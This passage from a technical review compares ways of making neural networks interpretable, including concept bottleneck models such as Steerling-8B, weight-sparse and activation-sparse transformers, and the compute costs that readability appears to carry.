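If networks do better without selective neurons, it is unclear why ordinary training produces them. The follow-up study by Ranadive and colleagues (2023) found that in a larger image network these neurons appeared within the first few passes through the data and then mostly faded. Suppressing them early damaged the finished network, while suppressing them later made little difference. The selective neurons in a trained network therefore seem to be left over from early training, perhaps from a simple shortcut that helped the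 network start learning. This does not fully agree with Leavitt and Morcos, who sometimes gained accuracy by discouraging selectivity throughout training, although they used smaller networks and smaller images.

### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes only one layer of the network readable. For example, a bird classifier first estimates concepts people have named, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those estimates alone. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the species.

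The model loses accuracy when the list of concepts omits something it needs. If two species differ only in tail shape and the list doesn't include it, the model cannot tell them apart. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes hybrid designs that recover some of the lost accuracy by adding a second channel that isn't tied to named concepts. A named concept can also carry information that its label doesn't describe, as when a value labelled "sports" also encodes gender.

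Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, has tried a hybrid design on a large scale. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe its Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Just before the output, the model splits its activity into three parts, so the score for each possible token is an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

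The company drew up a list of more than 33,000 named concepts and labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. The model learned three times as many unnamed concepts by itself. Each prediction uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed ones.

The remainder holds whatever the concepts fail to capture. A strict bottleneck would leave it out, which lowered accuracy in a test model with about 1.5 billion weights. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, accuracy levelled off at about 31% without the remainder and 36% with it. Guessing would score 25%, so the strict version lost nearly half of the model's gain over guessing, and the company kept the remainder.

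With the remainder in place, the concept layer's effect on training is harder to measure. The layer accounts for about 4% of Steerling's weights, compared with 89% in a model with 10 million weights, because the rest of the network grows much faster than the layer. Madsen and colleagues trained models of several sizes with and without the layer and concluded that it impairs training slightly, by an amount that does not grow with model size. But the layer distorted the results for their smallest models, and the fitted curves imply that adding it lowers the best achievable loss, which is hard to believe. They also did not train an ordinary 8-billion-weight model on the same data, which would have been the clearest comparison.

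They compared Steerling with other companies' models instead, all of which had used at least twice as much computation. Averaged over seven tests, it came out ahead of two of them, Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B. Splitting off the two mathematics tests gives a different picture:

| Model | Average of the five other tests | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 61.8% | 44.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.0% | 13.1% |
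| DeepSeek 7B | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.1% | 48.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.9% | 67.5% |

Steerling scored only 14.0% on GSM8K before a mid-training stage with extra mathematics and code, so its lead on that test probably reflects the data more than the design. It is slightly behind the two older models on the other tests. That is still a good result for the computation it used, so this design is unlikely to reduce performance much.

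The gain in readability is less clear. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for about 88% of the model's scores, but that figure combines named and unnamed concepts. The layers that determine which concepts are active are as opaque as those in any other model.

The concept layer also didn't prevent an ordinary training mistake. Steerling learns by filling in masked tokens, and the team raised the share of masked tokens during training because this had looked slightly better in a small test. In the full run, the score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter. The team saw the decline on MMLU, expected the model to recover, and worked out the cause only after pretraining had finished. The concept measurements did not show them how to respond.

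### Networks with most of their connections removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) have tried to make the whole computation readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. A neuron with only a few connections is easier to trace and less able to mix unrelated features.

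After each training step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it can keep two of the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, they become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. It still calculates gradients for the zeroed weights, so one of them can return if a later step makes it large enough. Training begins with all the weights in use, and the number kept usually falls over the first half of the run. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000.

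Gao and colleagues then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it well. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. To check circuits, the researchers froze parts of the model at their average activity. The model could still do the task when everything outside a circuit was frozen, but it performed much worse when the circuit itself was frozen.

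Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. This suggested that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this mistake, both in the readable model and in ordinary models of similar ability. So a readable network can help people find a flaw in an opaque one, even if using the readable one instead would take too much compute.

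Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models built to be readable need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model larger without adding nonzero weights improved both its loss and its readability, but training on more data usually lowered the loss while making the circuits bigger.

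*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined single weights in one of these models and in others. It found that people could explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

### Limiting active neurons instead

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found a much more efficient way to make neurons readable, at least in a tiny model. They allowed only a few neurons per layer to be active at a time, without restricting the weights. Their main model, trained on children's stories, has five layers of 8,192 neurons. For each token, it keeps the eight most active neurons in each layer and sets the others to zero.

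An earlier attempt at Anthropic had only encouraged neurons to compete. According to Barez and colleagues, the neurons that lost activated more weakly but still carried mixtures of features, and a later step in the network could amplify them again. Setting those neurons to exactly zero prevents this.

To score readability, a language model described each of 100 neurons and then used the description to guess which passages would activate it:

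| Network | Neurons per layer | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Sparse, eight active neurons | 8,192 | 86.6% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the improvement is large, and the comparison at equal width shows that it did not come just from having more neurons. Reaching the same loss took eight times as many neurons, but the computation could increase by less. The model has to calculate the input to all 8,192 neurons to find the top eight, but then needs the output weights of only those eight. A program that skipped the rest would do about four times as many multiplications in these layers as the ordinary model with the same loss.

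Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and fitted the curve

loss = 1.696 × width^−0.038 × active neurons^−0.015

Here width is a multiple of the model's basic size of 256. By this formula, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to offset the higher loss. They trained each model only once, on very simple text, so extending the curve to a modern chatbot would be rash. They also left the attention layers unchanged, and these carry out much of a language model's computation.

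### Why readability costs more

Readable networks might need more compute because mixing features is an efficient way to compute. The superposition hypothesis suggests this explanation, since a network that gives each feature its own neuron needs more neurons. Another possible explanation is that engineers have spent years adapting chips, software and training methods to ordinary dense networks.

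Hardware accounts for part of the extra computation needed to train weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units designed for multiplying dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units, which are better suited to scattered weights. Their training runs did not use software that skips zeros, so much of the computation was multiplication by zero. If a model needed 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one but used only one weight in 1,000, the two would do about the same number of multiplications by nonzero weights.

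Better software could therefore recover some of the loss. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) made more than 99% of the values in a language model's feedforward layers, which contain most of its weights, zero with a negligible effect on performance. They also wrote software that used this sparsity to speed up training and use. But their goal was speed, and a sparse network isn't necessarily readable.

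Gao and colleagues doubt that even specialised chips could completely close the gap in hardware efficiency. A chip can fetch a dense block of weights all at once, but scattered weights need separate routes. The wiring for those routes takes up space that could otherwise hold more arithmetic units.

Hardware does not easily explain other cases in which readability conflicted with lower loss or higher accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos used the same networks on the same machines, and accuracy still fell when they promoted selective neurons. Removing the remainder from Steerling's test model made it worse, and Gao and colleagues' circuits grew as training continued.

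It would help to split the cost into two parts:

extra cost = extra useful operations × extra cost of each operation

Researchers could train readable and ordinary networks of several sizes to the same loss and count only the multiplications that don't involve a zero. If the readable networks needed no more of these than the ordinary ones, their remaining inefficiency would come from hardware and software. If they needed many more, and the gap persisted as the networks grew, readable networks would probably be inherently less efficient to train. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to tune each kind of network separately and check that the readable ones stayed readable as the loss fell.

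The training method could still be the cause of a remaining gap, if efficient readable networks exist but are hard to find with gradient descent. Researchers could check this by training an ordinary network and then converting it to a readable one. If the converted network did better than one of the same size and sparsity trained from scratch, the training method would be the cause. Conversion has already shown some promise for attention. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and others, who took a trained language model and trained it further until each attention head looked at only a few tokens. The model performed almost as well as before, so much of the complexity in its attention had apparently been unnecessary.
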